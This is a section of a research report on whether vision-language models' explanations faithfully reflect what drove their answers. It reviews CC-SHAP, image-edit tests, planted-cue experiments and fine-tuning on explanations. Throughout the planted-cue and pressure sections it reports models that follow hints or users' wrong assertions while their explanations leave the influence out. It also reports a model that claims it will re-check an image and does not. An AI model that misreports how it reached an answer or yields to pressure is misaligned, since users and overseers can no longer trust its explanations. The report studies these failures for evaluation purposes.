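Parcalabescu and Frank tested four models from 2023 and 2024, each with seven billion parameters. VQA is a set of open-ended questions about images, and VALSE asks the model to choose between a correct caption and a slightly altered one. These results are for explanations written after the answer:

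| Model | Text's share of contributions to the answer (VQA) | Text's share of contributions to the explanation (VQA) | CC-SHAP on VQA | Average CC-SHAP on VALSE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BakLLaVA | 87% | 63% | 0.22 | −0.04 |
| LLaVA-NeXT-Mistral | 97% | 69% | −0.07 | −0.06 |
| LLaVA-NeXT-Vicuna | 89% | 84% | 0.12 | −0.05 |
| mPLUG-Owl3 | 85% | 83% | 0.43 | 0.12 |

All four models relied more on the image when explaining an answer than when giving it. Parcalabescu and Frank call this an inconsistency and ask why a model would turn to the image to justify a decision that barely used it. Part of the gap may be harmless, because an explanation usually has to describe the image, while an answer can be a single letter. Even a faithful explanation might therefore draw more on the image, so it is hard to say how low a score must be to indicate a fault.

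CC-SHAP needs no image editor or judge, and it can be used on open-ended questions, where simple edit tests are often unreliable. Several older tests gave scores of exactly 0% or 100% on such questions, because a change of wording is easily mistaken for a change of answer. For example, after one edit to the text, a model's description of where a horse was standing changed from "on the sidewalk" to "city intersection", and it is unclear whether that is a different answer.

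However, CC-SHAP does not check what an explanation says. A model could misread the badge, use the misreading for both the answer and the explanation, and get a high score. The measure also needs access to the model's word probabilities, and it is slow, taking about 25 minutes per example for the LLaVA-NeXT models on one graphics processor. More recent work trains a separate model to estimate Shapley values, as *Do VLMs Answer Without Looking?* (2026) does for Qwen3-VL-8B.

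### Which answer the evidence supports

Evidence can affect a model's decision and still push it towards the wrong option. *Visual Evidence Under Cross-Examination* (October 2026) illustrates this with a picture of a boy holding a blue umbrella and a woman holding a red one. If the question is about the boy's umbrella, a close-up of it should make the model more likely to answer "blue". A close-up of the woman's umbrella should have no effect, even if the model reads its colour correctly. If the question is about the woman's umbrella, the same close-up should make "red" more likely.

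The study turns these expectations into a benchmark of 28,000 problems, with 960 set aside for the full range of interventions. It compares the probability of each option with and without the extra evidence. The main measure, transfer, is the rise in the newly supported option's probability divided by the rise that the original, valid evidence gave the first option. It is capped at 1. If the close-up of the boy's umbrella raises the probability of "blue" by 20 percentage points, and the close-up of the woman's raises the probability of "red" by 10, transfer is 0.5. The average includes only problems where the original evidence raised the first option's probability by more than one percentage point.

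The researchers compared several systems that combine visual evidence with a model's initial judgement, giving each system the same evidence. The most accurate system answered 84.58% of the questions correctly, but its transfer was only 0.072. The researchers' own system, RIVET, had an accuracy of 83.33% and a transfer of 0.651, while a comparison system of similar capacity had 84.27% and 0.512. Accuracy alone therefore barely revealed that the most accurate system was crediting evidence to the wrong option.

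Because transfer changes the question along with the evidence, some of the rise may come from the new question. Another test kept the question fixed and compared relevant evidence with evidence about the wrong object. Relevant evidence helped RIVET and the comparison system about equally, but irrelevant evidence influenced RIVET less than the other system. These results make it more likely that the difference in transfer is real.

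Measuring probabilities also helps when the answer stays the same. If the model still answers "car" without the headlights but is less confident, the headlights probably contributed to the answer. However, the study does not examine written explanations, and its method needs a fixed list of options and a clear link between each piece of evidence and one option. Researchers test separately whether a model's own sentences about the image affect its answer, by corrupting those sentences.

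### Objections to intervention tests

An edited photograph may look unnatural. For example, Ding and colleagues instruct the editor to replace a firefighter's hose with a cello, which is physically possible but which a model will rarely have seen. The model might respond to the picture's oddness, or answer from what it expects to see. Checking that the edit is local does not rule out either possibility.

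A better safeguard is to compare the edit with similar edits elsewhere in the image. Working in the model's internal representation of the image, *Evidence-RL* (2026) blurs the region that should contain the evidence and measures how much less likely the answer becomes. It then does the same to other regions of equal size and uses the result as a training reward. If the model is merely sensitive to disturbance, blurring any of these regions should have a similar effect. The control is imperfect because the evidence region is chosen to contain an object and the others may be plain background, but it removes much of the doubt about whether disturbance alone explains the drop.

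Researchers can also avoid artificial pictures by withholding a whole input. In *I Don't Miss You, but I Do*, Javadov, Schoess and von Wangenheim (2026) gave ten models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5, only part of the available information. In one task, a model saw a film's plot summary or its poster, named the film's genres, and stated what it would answer if it had both. The researchers then supplied the missing part. The typical model changed its answer for 70.1% of films, but the median rate of predicted changes was at most 9.6% in each of the four tasks. The 70.1% figure is probably too high, because adding or dropping a single genre counted as a change and the second prompt was worded differently. Still, changes outnumbered predicted changes in 78 of 80 comparisons, and in the other two no answers changed. Newer models evidently still misjudge what their answers depend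 on.

CC-SHAP faces a different objection, which is that its attributions may themselves be unfaithful. Hiding pieces of an input also creates unnatural inputs, and there are far too many combinations to test them all. An input with 40 pieces has about a trillion, of which the method samples 81. Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics*, checked CC-SHAP and other measures on text models whose reasons they could partly control. They gave one copy of a model the false fact that the capital of France is Berlin, and another copy that it is London. Both copies should deny that Paris is the capital, but for different reasons, so each copy's explanation is unfaithful to the other. A good measure should score a copy's own explanation as more faithful than the other copy's.

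CC-SHAP did so between 32% and 94% of the time, depending on the task and model, and was often close to the 50% expected from guessing. A test that inserted random words into the question scored zero, partly because it usually produced the same result for both explanations and ties counted as failures. Measures based on changes in probability did much better than yes-or-no versions of the same measures. The attempts to alter facts did not always succeed, which makes the results less certain, but the results are still a good reason not to treat a CC-SHAP score as the truth about a model. Ding and colleagues' paper compares their test's scores only with human judgements and does not include an equivalent check.

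A hidden common cause is harder to deal with. When the badge changes to "pharmacist", something inside the model may change and produce both a new answer and a new explanation, with no direct link between the two. Parcalabescu and Frank therefore argue that such tests measure whether a model's outputs are consistent with each other. They consider this consistency necessary but not sufficient for faithfulness, because the processes behind the answer and the explanation could be quite different.

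When a model answers first and explains afterwards, the answer and explanation unavoidably share a cause, which can be harmless. If the badge led to both the answer and the sentence about the badge, the sentence is accurate. A shared cause is a problem when the model's reasoning is supposed to produce the answer. Researchers can test for this by replacing the reasoning and keeping the question the same. *Correlation or Causation* (Fu, Bao and colleagues, 2025) did this with text-only models. Random reasoning lowered GPT-4's accuracy on multiplication from 81.6% to 4.0%, so its answers depended on the written steps. Its answers on addition depended much less on the steps, since random reasoning only lowered accuracy from 99.8% to 99.4%, while a misleading hint in the question lowered it to 82.6%.

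The reverse experiment changes the image and keeps the reasoning. *Are VLMs Seeing or Just Saying?* (2026) swapped the image just after a model had written that it would look again. The accuracy of Qwen3-VL-235B-Thinking fell from 88.8% to 34.1%, because it mostly continued from its earlier text. Accuracy recovered almost completely when the user explicitly asked the model to look again. The written reasoning influenced the answer, but the model's statement that it would check the image was false.

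Finally, an explanation can pass a test and still be unfaithful. Ding and colleagues acknowledge this and describe their method as a way to find failures. A faithful explanation can also fail, because the model may have used the shape of the ball in the original picture but misread the edited one. Success on one test also does not guarantee success on another. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* found that training text models to do better on one measure of faithfulness did not consistently improve their results on others.

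The largest gap in explanation-driven testing is that it edits only what the explanation mentions. If the model chose "nurse" because the user suggested it, but the explanation cites only the corridor, the test will edit the corridor and leave the user's suggestion in place.

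## Testing for influences the explanation leaves out

To catch an omission, an experimenter has to know what influenced the answer before reading the explanation. In the planted-cue test, the experimenter supplies that influence. They ask a question, then ask it again with a cue that endorses one of the options, keeping the real evidence in the image the same. If the model switches to the endorsed option, the cue is the likely cause, and an explanation that doesn't mention it is incomplete. For the photograph of the cardiologist, the cue could be the user's remark "I think she's a nurse".

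The test comes from text-only work. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) recounts an experiment in which Turpin and colleagues (2023) always put the right option in the same position in a prompt's examples. This cut models' accuracy on new questions by up to 36%, but their explanations never mentioned the pattern.

### Cues for and against the truth

Balasubramanian and colleagues brought the test to 12 vision-language models. They used 100 questions from CV-Bench, a benchmark of visual perception, each asking which of two objects is closer to the camera. Every question came in two versions, one with a cue that favoured the right answer and one with a cue that opposed it. There were six kinds of cue:

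| | In the text | In the image |
|---|---|---|
| Hint | "According to me, the answer is (A)" | A hint written on the picture |
| Marking | Asterisks around one option's letter | A thicker box around one object |
| Position | The order of the options | Which object is on the left |

The accuracy gap is the model's accuracy when the cue favours the correct answer minus its accuracy when the cue opposes it. If a model answers 90 of the 100 questions correctly with favourable cues and 60 with opposing ones, the gap is 30 percentage points. Comparing two cued versions also works when the cue is position, which has no cue-free version because one object has to be on the left.

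A gap could arise by chance, so the researchers applied McNemar's test, which uses only the pairs where one answer is right and the other is wrong. If *a* pairs are right only with the favourable cue and *b* are right only with the opposing one, the statistic is (*a* − *b*)²/(*a* + *b*). With *a* = 35 and *b* = 5, it is 900/40 = 22.5, far above the 3.84 needed for significance at the 5% level. The researchers then calculated the acknowledgment rate on the 35 pairs where the opposing cue appears to have led the model to a wrong answer.

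GPT-4.1 sorted the chains of thought into three classes. "Relied on" means the model gave its answer at least partly because of the cue, "discarded" means it mentioned the cue but treated it as irrelevant, and "unmentioned" means it never mentioned the cue. Balasubramanian and colleagues count only the first class as faithful, since a model that dismisses a hint and then changes its answer to match has misreported how it reached that answer. Their measure is therefore stricter than counting every acknowledgment of the cue, which would include the first two classes.

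The four models trained by reinforcement learning (QVQ-72B, o4-mini, and Gemini 2.5 Flash and Pro) had smaller accuracy gaps, and their explanations mentioned relying on cues much more often. For the other eight models, the rate of such mentions was near zero, regardless of the gap's size. Two of those eight also reason in steps, which suggests that step-by-step reasoning is not enough to make explanations mention the cues. *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (2025) found the same difference in text-only models and suggested that rule-based rewards cause it. Neither comparison isolates the cause, because the models also differ in size and developer. The rates can still be low after reinforcement learning. Barez and colleagues cite a text-only test in which Claude 3.7 Sonnet's explanations mentioned a planted answer about 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1's about 39%.

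Models cited image cues less often than text cues, and subtle cues less often than explicit ones. They almost never cited an object's position or the thickness of its box. Balasubramanian and colleagues suspect that models mention whatever would sound like a reasonable basis for an answer. Results on unedited photographs partly supported this. Models cited the background in 41% to 94% of the relevant cases when asked whether a bird was a land or water bird, but almost never cited gender when judging hair colour. The researchers acknowledge that they have no theory for the difference.

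Whether a cue is written in words may matter more than whether it appears in the prompt or the image. Sánchez Villegas and colleagues added hints to mathematics problems whose full text was inside the image. Moving a written hint from the prompt into the image usually made little difference to its influence, or to how easily a second model could detect that influence in the chain of thought.

The same experiments showed a drawback of the models that disclosed more. When the second model was told that there might be a hint, it could often find references to it in the chains of reasoning-trained models. Outside an experiment, however, a checker would not be told which cue to look for. When the second model was asked only whether an answer relied on text or on the image, it often misclassified the hint's influence as real visual reasoning, because the long chains had worked the hint into a coherent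 account. The influence was easier to detect in the shorter chains of ordinary instruction-following models, which visibly clashed with the image.

### Chains that switch answers

Some chains in Balasubramanian and colleagues' experiments began with correct reasoning and then switched to the answer the cue favoured, as in the refrigerator example described earlier. Another chain gave reasons why the hinted answer was spatially impossible, then adopted it on the grounds that the hint had to be followed. These switches were more common when the cue favoured a wrong answer, so an inconsistent chain can be a sign of a cue's influence even if it never mentions the cue. This sign is weaker for image cues, which produced fewer switches. The instructions to GPT-4.1 also defined a sudden change of mind as an inconsistency, so it may have flagged some self-corrections.

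Newer models often leave no such trace. In *Talked Out of the Truth*, Islam, Okuyama and colleagues (2026) tested five reasoning models, including GPT-5.4-Mini and Claude Sonnet 4.6, on questions they had first answered correctly. A user then asserted a wrong answer. Averaged over five styles of pressure, the rate at which models adopted it ranged from 17% (Gemini 3 Flash) to 60% (Mistral Small 4). The reasoning nearly always changed to match the wrong answer, and the rates for reasoning and answers differed by only 1.4 percentage points on average. On pictures of clocks, the first sign was usually a changed reading of the clock face. Such a response would pass a consistency check. The tasks and cues differ from those of 2025, so these results don't prove that models have changed over time.

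### More disclosure without more resistance

Models that mention cues more often may not be handling them better. In *Beyond What They Say*, Rahimiakbar, Baghal Asl and colleagues (2026) tested this by recording whether the model followed the cue in each response and whether its explanation acknowledged the cue. They count a response as an error if the model chooses the wrong option that the cue points to, and as resistance if it does not choose that option, even if it picks another wrong one.

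Their main example uses scenes of coloured polygons. Qwen2.5-VL-7B correctly reported that an eight-sided polygon was purple, but answered "red" when marks in the image endorsed that option. The researchers took 50 scenes that the model had answered correctly without cues. They tested each with a misleading image mark, then with the same mark plus a misleading text hint:

| | Image mark only | Image mark and text hint |
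|---|---|---|
| Followed, acknowledged | 4 | 43 |
| Followed, not acknowledged (silent failure) | 40 | 6 |
| Resisted, acknowledged | 3 | 0 |
| Resisted, not acknowledged | 3 | 1 |
| Total | 50 | 50 |

The first two rows add up to the errors, which rose from 44 (88%) to 49 (98%). Silent failures fell from 40 (80%) to 6 (12%). The two rates are linked by a simple formula:

Silent failure rate = error rate × (1 − share of errors acknowledged)

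The silent failure rate is 44/50 × (1 − 4/44) = 40/50 with the mark alone and 49/50 × (1 − 43/49) = 6/50 with the hint added. This rate can fall because the model makes fewer errors or because it acknowledges more of them. Here the model made more errors, so the whole fall came from acknowledgment. If it had still acknowledged only 4 errors in 44, the rate would have risen to about 89%.

The 85% reduction in silent failures does not by itself show that the model learned to resist the cues, because a response can acknowledge a cue and still follow it. "The hint says red, but the polygon is purple" and "The hint says red, so I choose red" both count as acknowledgments. With both cues present, all 43 responses that mentioned a cue also followed it, and the only response that resisted mentioned neither.

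The fall in silent failures is much more certain than the rise in errors. The 95% confidence interval is 56 to 80 percentage points for the fall and 2 to 18 for the rise. After a correction for all 24 comparisons in the study, the interval for the rise includes zero. The researchers also chose this comparison as their main one after the fact. Neither problem undermines their argument, which requires only a case in which disclosure rose steeply and errors did not fall.

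The text hint made the endorsement stronger, repeated it, and gave the model something easy to mention, all at once, so we can't conclude that acknowledging a cue makes a model more likely to follow it.

The other models had between 4 and 9 billion parameters. The researchers tested them on polygons and on everyday photographs with recoloured objects:

| Task | Model | Scenes | Errors, mark only → both cues | Silent failures, mark only → both cues |
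|---|---|---|---|---|
| Polygons | Qwen2.5-VL | 50 | 44 → 49 | 40 → 6 |
| Polygons | Qwen3.5 | 48 | 8 → 24 | 2 → 0 |
| Polygons | InternVL3.5 | 33 | 31 → 33 | 4 → 0 |
| Polygons | Gemma 3 | 18 | 15 → 16 | 7 → 11 |
| Photographs | Qwen2.5-VL | 68 | 19 → 57 | 19 → 49 or 50 |
| Photographs | Qwen3.5 | 45 | 0 → 8 | 0 → 2 |
| Photographs | InternVL3.5 | 41 | 12 → 27 | 12 → 14 |
| Photographs | Gemma 3 | 26 | 8 → 24 | 7 → 23 |

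Errors rose in every row, but silent failures fell only on polygons, and only for three of the four models. Qwen3.5 is the clearest example of how little mentioning a cue can reveal about whether the model followed it. With both cues on polygons, it acknowledged a cue in all 48 responses, but followed the cues in 24 and resisted them in the other 24.

These samples are small, and each covers only questions that the model had answered correctly without cues. Qwen2.5-VL had answered only half of the original 100 polygon scenes correctly, so some of its 50 correct answers may have been lucky guesses that were easy to overturn. The labels look sound, since the judge model agreed with the final human labels on 112 of 113 judgements in an audit.

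In small runs with commercial models, when both cues were misleading, GPT-6 Luna made 19 errors on 22 questions about art style and visual similarity, all of them silent, but none on 48 recoloured photographs. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite made 20 errors on 42 polygon scenes and acknowledged a cue every time. A single silent failure rate for a model would hide differences between tasks.

### Mentioning the hint and omitting the mark

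An explanation can acknowledge one cue and leave out another. With both cues on polygons, Qwen2.5-VL made errors in 49 of 50 scenes. Its explanations named only the text hint in 35 of those errors, only the image mark in three, both in five and neither in six. The model therefore made an error and left out the mark in 41 of the 50 scenes, compared with 40 of 50 when the mark was the only cue, so the apparent improvement came from mentions of the text. Researchers who plant two cues should score each one separately.

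Asking a model to disclose cues doesn't reliably help either. Rahimiakbar and colleagues tested an "evidence-first" prompt that told the model to give its visual evidence and acknowledge any cues. On 40 polygon scenes, Qwen2.5-VL's silent failures fell from six to none, but it still made 39 errors. On 65 photographs, errors rose from 54 to 62, and silent failures rose from 46 or 47 to 60. Across 12 combinations of model and task, the prompt increased errors in seven, reduced them in three and made no difference in two.

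A warning in the cue itself had a similar effect. When the text said the suggestion came from an earlier annotator and might be incorrect, silent failures on 49 polygon scenes fell from 39 to 5, while the number of errors stayed at 43.

### What silence shows

A model might leave a cue out of its explanation because it detected the cue's influence and withheld it, because it never perceived the cue, or because the cue affected the answer in a form the model couldn't describe.

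Failure to perceive the image mark is a poor explanation for errors made when the mark was the only cue. Qwen2.5-VL answered all 50 questions correctly without the mark and switched to the marked option on 44 of them when it was added, so information from the mark must have reached the process that chose the answer. When both cues were present, the text hint alone could explain an error, and the model may have missed the mark. Rahimiakbar and colleagues did not separately ask the models whether they could identify the mark, which would have helped to establish whether they had missed it.

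For some of the models, they also tested the internal state just before the answer. Using a set of image-only polygon scenes, they copied this state into a text-only prompt and measured how strongly it favoured the endorsed wrong option. For Qwen2.5-VL, adding the cue raised this measure from 20.7% to 46.5% in 13 cases where the explanation didn't mention the cue, and from 9.0% to 73.5% in four cases where it did. The internal state thus contained a preference for the wrong answer even when the explanation left out the cue, but this is not evidence that it also contained a record of where the preference came from.

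Other experiments confirm that information about an image can be present in a model without reaching its output. Zhang (2026), in *The Visual Insensitivity Gap*, studied 83 examples in which blurring the relevant part of the image barely affected one model's output. A simple classifier using the image encoders of six models could tell blurred from clean images 72% to 79% of the time, but blurring changed the models' most likely next word in only 2% to 11% of cases. *Arbitration Failure, Not Perceptual Blindness* (2026) compared pictures such as a blue banana and a yellow one, and found that how strongly a model registered the unusual colour barely predicted whether it would answer correctly. These cases differ from silent failures, in which the information affects the answer and is missing only from the explanation.

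One possible reason is that some visual details have no ready name. In *VLMs Need Words*, Shahgir, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked models to match shapes across two images. Qwen3-VL-8B matched familiar shapes such as stars 99.7% of the time but invented squiggles only 57.1%, although its internal representations were good enough to match 86.1% of the squiggles. Step-by-step reasoning lowered accuracy on squiggles to 37.7%, apparently because the model made up descriptions. A slightly thicker box may be similarly hard to put into words, although the study did not test misleading cues.

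Eldagla, ElShafei and Anter (2026), in *Uncertainty, Not Concealment*, tested directly for concealment. They gave four older models chest X-rays with reports that didn't match, and asked whether the image supported or contradicted the report. None of the models answered "contradicts". A classifier could detect the mismatch from their internal states, but only weakly, scoring about 0.65 where 0.5 is chance. The researchers then tried to bring out a hidden answer in one model. Strengthening the internal signal produced more "inconclusive" answers but no "contradicts" answers. Removing the "inconclusive" option produced "contradicts" answers in at most 3% of mismatched cases, compared with 1.3% of matched ones.

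Eldagla and colleagues conclude that the models were uncertain and had no concealed answer. This is evidence against concealment in one model and one medical task. The evidence would be stronger if they had first shown that the model could answer "contradicts" in an obvious case, a check they leave to future work.

Silence may also be a matter of brevity. Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, argue that any explanation has to leave things out, so an omitted hint may make it incomplete without making it unfaithful. They sampled 128 responses to each question from text-only models and kept the *n* responses that followed the hint. If *c* of these mention it, the chance that at least one of *k* randomly chosen responses does so is:

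1 − C(*n* − *c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*)

Here C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* items from *n*. For a hint attributed to a Stanford professor, Gemma 3 4B reached nearly 0.9 with 16 responses. For hints in metadata or marked with black squares, small models barely improved with more responses. Zaman and Srivastava infer that models can mention some influences but don't always do so.

This measure is lenient. If 10 of 100 responses mention the hint, a sample of 16 has about an 84% chance of including a mention, but a user normally sees one response and has a 90% chance of getting one that doesn't mention the hint. The judge that looked for mentions was also unreliable, because only 36% of the mentions it reported were real and it found only 31% of the real ones.

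Their other experiment is more persuasive. They took reasoning chains that a model had written after seeing a hint, but without mentioning it, and paired them with the original question with the hint removed. The chains still made the hinted answer more likely in many settings. The written reasoning had therefore carried part of the hint's influence and was more than a justification added afterwards.

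Experiments that replace a whole chain of reasoning need care, because the chain can reveal the answer. Islam and colleagues restored models' own correct reasoning while leaving the user's pressure in place, which corrected 79.2% of the wrong answers on mathematics problems and 31.4% on pathology images. Rahimiakbar and colleagues controlled for the revealed answer in a test of Qwen2.5-VL on 50 photographs. The model gave 30 correct answers when supplied with its earlier reasoning, 38 when supplied with only its earlier answer, and one when supplied with the reasoning without the answer.

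Barez and colleagues set a higher standard than Zaman and Srivastava. They expect an explanation to give every cause that was critical to the answer, such as a decisive hint, though not every internal computation. If a model calls the cardiologist a nurse because the user did, but its explanation mentions only the hospital corridor, the reader can't predict that the model would have answered "doctor" without the user's remark. The explanation is then inadequate even if the model concealed nothing.

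## Fine-tuning on written explanations

The most direct way to teach a model to explain its answers is to train it on examples. Each example contains an image, a question, the correct answer and an explanation. For the photograph of the cardiologist, the model might learn to write "Her badge reads 'cardiologist', and a cardiologist is a doctor. The answer is B." Training reduces a loss, which for a text of words w₁, w₂, … is:

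L = −Σ log p(wₜ | image, question, w₁ … wₜ₋₁)

The loss falls as the model gives a higher probability to each word of the example, given the words before it. It doesn't measure how the model would have reached B by itself. A model that relies on the white coat can learn to write the sentence about the badge just as well as a model that reads the badge, so any gain in faithfulness is a side effect.

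### Explanations by people, programs and models

Most work uses three collections of human explanations:

| | VQA-X | A-OKVQA | e-SNLI-VE (2021 version) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Answer a question about a photograph | Answer a question that needs outside knowledge | Say whether a photograph supports a sentence, contradicts it or leaves it open |
| Size | 32,886 question-answer pairs | 24,903 questions | 430,796 image-sentence pairs |
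| Explanations | 41,817, usually one per training pair | Three per question | Adapted from a text-only collection |
| Average length | 8.6 words | 11.0 words | 12.4 words (training set) |

Park and colleagues built VQA-X for their early explanation system. They avoided questions such as "What is the color of the banana?" because people find it hard to justify naming a colour. They also included 6,800 complementary pairs, in which the same question has different answers for two similar photographs. These pairs help show whether a model explains the particular image or repeats a stock reason for that type of question.

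Schwenk, Khandelwal and colleagues (2022) designed the questions in *A-OKVQA* to require more than recognising an object. One example shows a cake with the number 30 on it, and the reader has to know the custom of putting a person's age on a cake to infer that it's for a birthday. Crowd-workers saw each question with its answer options and explained in one or two sentences why a particular answer was correct, including any facts that the image didn't show.

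The history of e-SNLI-VE shows how errors get into such data. An earlier text-only dataset paired captions with sentences, and its successor replaced each caption with the photograph it described. This introduced labeling errors because a photograph shows more than its caption describes. For example, the caption "A man and woman getting married" leaves open whether they are inside a church, but the photograph shows an outdoor wedding. *e-SNLI-VE* (Do, Camburu and colleagues, 2020) corrected labels in the category with the most errors and added human explanations.

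*e-ViL* introduced the larger version in the table. In a sample of 535 items, 38.6% of the "leaves it open" labels were wrong, and 36% of the explanations were incorrect once the photograph had replaced the caption. The researchers relabelled the validation and test sets by hand but relied on automatic filters for the training set. One filter removed explanations that discussed wording, such as those containing "synonym" or "rephrasing". In the final dataset, raters said that 82.8% of explanations justified the answer at least weakly, compared with 91.4% for VQA-X. But a reader can guess many VQA-X explanations from the answer, such as "She is riding a wave on a surfboard" from "surfing".

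A program can produce explanations more cheaply than people can. In *REX*, Chen and Zhao (2022) generated 1,040,830 explanations from scene graphs, which list the objects in a picture with their properties and relations. To answer "Is the plate on the table both dirty and silver?", the program finds the table, finds the plate on it, checks both properties and combines the results. It then writes that the plate is dirty but not silver, so the answer is no. This explanation accurately reports the program's steps, but a neural network trained to produce the same explanation may reach its answer by different steps.

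Large models now write many of the explanations used for fine-tuning. *Towards Rationale-Answer Alignment of LVLMs via Self-Rationale Calibration* (Wu, Yan and colleagues, 2025) gave Qwen2-VL-72B about 57,000 questions with their correct answers and asked it for explanations. A model can also generate examples for its own training, as in the ILLUME method.

### Filters and what they miss

Wu and colleagues used a second model, Qwen2.5-72B, to check whether each explanation supported the answer, was coherent and agreed with general knowledge. About 43,000 examples passed. These criteria don't test whether the explanation matches the image, and Qwen2.5-72B takes only text as input, so an explanation citing an X-ray that isn't in the image could pass if it supported the answer "doctor".

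Another common filter is the round trip. The developer gives a model the explanation without the answer and discards the example if the model can't recover the answer. This removes explanations that contradict the answer or contain too little information. However, "She is obviously a doctor" passes because it states the answer, even though it cites no evidence.

Teacher quality limits the trained model's explanations even after filtering. Lee and colleagues, who trained four small models to explain whether images were persuasive, checked samples of their training explanations. Between 98.1% and 100% supported the answer, but only 79.9% to 85.6% were accurate about the image. The trained models' explanations were also almost always consistent with their answers but less well grounded in the image.

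### Three early methods

Sammani and colleagues trained NLX-GPT to write an answer and its explanation as one text, such as "yes because the ground is wet and people are using umbrellas". They argued that this ties the explanation to the reasoning behind the answer. But NLX-GPT writes the answer first, so the explanation can depend on the answer but cannot influence it.

Their two tests checked other properties. In the first, a small language model read the question and the explanation and tried to predict the answer. On VQA-X, it was right 77.8% of the time with NLX-GPT's explanations and 86.4% with human ones. The second test measured how similar the explanations were when the question stayed the same and the images were similar. High similarity suggests stock phrases, although similar images can also deserve similar explanations.

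*From Wrong To Right* (Ge, Subramanian et al., 2023) introduced ReVisE, which revises an explanation several times. The model writes an answer and explanation, uses the explanation to extract new features from the image, and then answers again. It stops when the answer no longer changes, or after five rounds. For most datasets, ReVisE needed only 5% of the human explanations, though it used all of them for VQA-X. The main test of the revision step covered only questions the model had first answered incorrectly. It probably overstates the benefit, because it couldn't detect cases where revision changed correct answers to wrong ones.

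*RAPPER* (Chang, Huang and colleagues, 2024) combined model-written explanations with reinforcement learning. It gave a text-only model, LLaMA-65B, each question with its correct answer and human explanation, and asked for supporting facts. After applying a round-trip filter to these facts, it trained a generator to produce such facts from the image and question. A second component used the generator's facts to write the answer and explanation. Reinforcement learning then rewarded the generator when its facts raised the probability of the correct answer and when the final explanation resembled the human one.

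Chang and colleagues report more "faithful" explanations, but their automatic measure, RefCLIPScore, compares each explanation with the image and with human references, so it measures what this report calls visual grounding and similarity to human writing. The score fell from 66.00 to 65.66 when they added facts from LLaMA, which had no access to the images, and rose to 67.05 after reinforcement learning.

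### Why overlap scores say little about faithfulness

All three papers relied heavily on scores that compare a generated explanation with a human-written reference. BLEU measures the share of generated words and short phrases that also appear in the reference, and penalizes very short texts. CIDEr works similarly but gives more weight to phrases that are rare in the dataset.

Suppose the reference for the cardiologist's photograph is "Her badge reads 'cardiologist'." The false explanation "Her badge reads 'pharmacist'" shares three of its four words with the reference, while the true explanation "The tag says she treats hearts" shares none. A valid explanation can also give a completely different reason from the reference. *e-ViL* gives the example of a happy girl, where either her smile or her team's goal could explain the answer.

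*e-ViL* compared these scores with human ratings of 3,566 explanations. On a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 means identical rankings, the correlation was 0.216 for BLEU-4, which counts matching phrases of up to four words, and 0.245 for CIDEr. The highest correlation was only 0.293, for BERTScore, which compares meanings as well as words. On VCR, a dataset of film scenes with more speculative explanations, the correlation for BLEU-4 fell to 0.038.

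Comparisons between systems show the same problem. On e-SNLI-VE, NLX-GPT scored 12.9 on BLEU-4, against 9.6 for the previous best system, but human raters scored its explanations slightly lower, at 67.4 against 68.9. A system that received only the question and answer, without the image, reached 9.5 on BLEU-4, so the metric barely distinguished it from the previous best system.

These scores would not measure faithfulness even if they matched human ratings perfectly, because they only compare the model's explanation with a reference written by someone who knew nothing about the model's decision. RAPPER also uses CIDEr as a reward, so its higher CIDEr score afterwards partly reflects direct training on that score.

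### Training the same explanations in both orders

Liang and colleagues also tested how fine-tuning changes the agreement between answer-first and explanation-first generation. For A-OKVQA, they used the 17,000 training questions with human explanations. Their two models, Qwen2.5-VL-7B and LLaVA-1.5-7B, answered almost perfectly when given these explanations, so the explanations clearly pointed to the right answers.

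The researchers considered the human explanations in e-SNLI-VE too loosely tied to the labels, so they had Qwen write new ones for 100,000 training examples, giving it the correct label each time. They then checked that each explanation led back to that label. Qwen also wrote explanations for Winoground, a test in which a model must match two pictures to two captions that use the same words in a different order. The researchers split Winoground's 400 items evenly between training and testing, and each item provided four matching questions.

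Every example appeared in both orders. If x is the image and question, R the explanation and A the correct answer, the loss is:

L = −(E[log P(R, A | x)] + E[log P(A, R | x)])

E is the average over the training examples. The first term trains the model to write the explanation and then the answer, and splits into log P(R | x) + log P(A | x, R). The second term trains the reverse order and splits into log P(A | x) + log P(R | x, A). The model therefore learns to give the same answer whether or not an explanation comes first.

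These are the results on e-SNLI-VE before and after training, as percentages. F1 combines the share of a label's cases that the model finds with how often it is right when it gives that label.

| Model and label | F1, explanation first | F1, answer first | Agreement between orders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, supports | 81.3 → 83.4 | 81.7 → 87.1 | 83.9 → 88.2 |
| Qwen, leaves open | 55.1 → 71.0 | 54.1 → 73.5 | 70.3 → 86.3 |
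| Qwen, contradicts | 79.2 → 87.4 | 52.1 → 88.4 | 58.1 → 93.5 |
| LLaVA, supports | 63.3 → 80.5 | 67.2 → 83.4 | 88.3 → 89.3 |
| LLaVA, leaves open | 14.2 → 67.6 | 11.4 → 72.6 | 69.0 → 75.5 |
| LLaVA, contradicts | 62.4 → 83.5 | 75.6 → 86.4 | 63.5 → 92.4 |

Qwen's agreement rose most on contradictions, from 58.1% to 93.5%. Before training, Qwen did much better on these items when it explained first. After training, it did slightly better when it answered first, as in every row of the table. The model had apparently learned to recognise contradictions without explaining them first.

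Higher accuracy explains part of the rise in agreement. If a model is right 90% of the time in each order, the two sets of answers must agree on at least 80% of questions, whatever the explanations contain. Cleaner formatting may have helped too, since explanation-first responses often broke the required format before training.

The results on A-OKVQA are harder to attribute to accuracy. On the easier questions, LLaVA's agreement rose from 82.2% to 90.5%, while its accuracy rose by less than three points in either order. Its answers became more stable, but a stable answer can still come with a bad explanation. One question was what some orange vehicles at an airport were for. The trained LLaVA correctly chose "air traffic" in both orders, but when it answered first, its explanation was that the vehicles carried passengers.

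Results on Winoground show why agreement is not enough on its own as a measure. Training largely removed LLaVA's bias toward choosing the first picture. When the second picture was correct, agreement fell from 98.7% to 52.5%, while accuracy rose from 0.8% to 50.5% with the explanation first and 65.0% with the answer first. When the first picture was correct, accuracy fell from about 95% to 51.5% with the explanation first and 39.0% with the answer first. Averaged over both cases, accuracy before and after training was close to the 50% expected from guessing. Training had mostly replaced a fixed bias with less predictable errors, which is why agreement fell.

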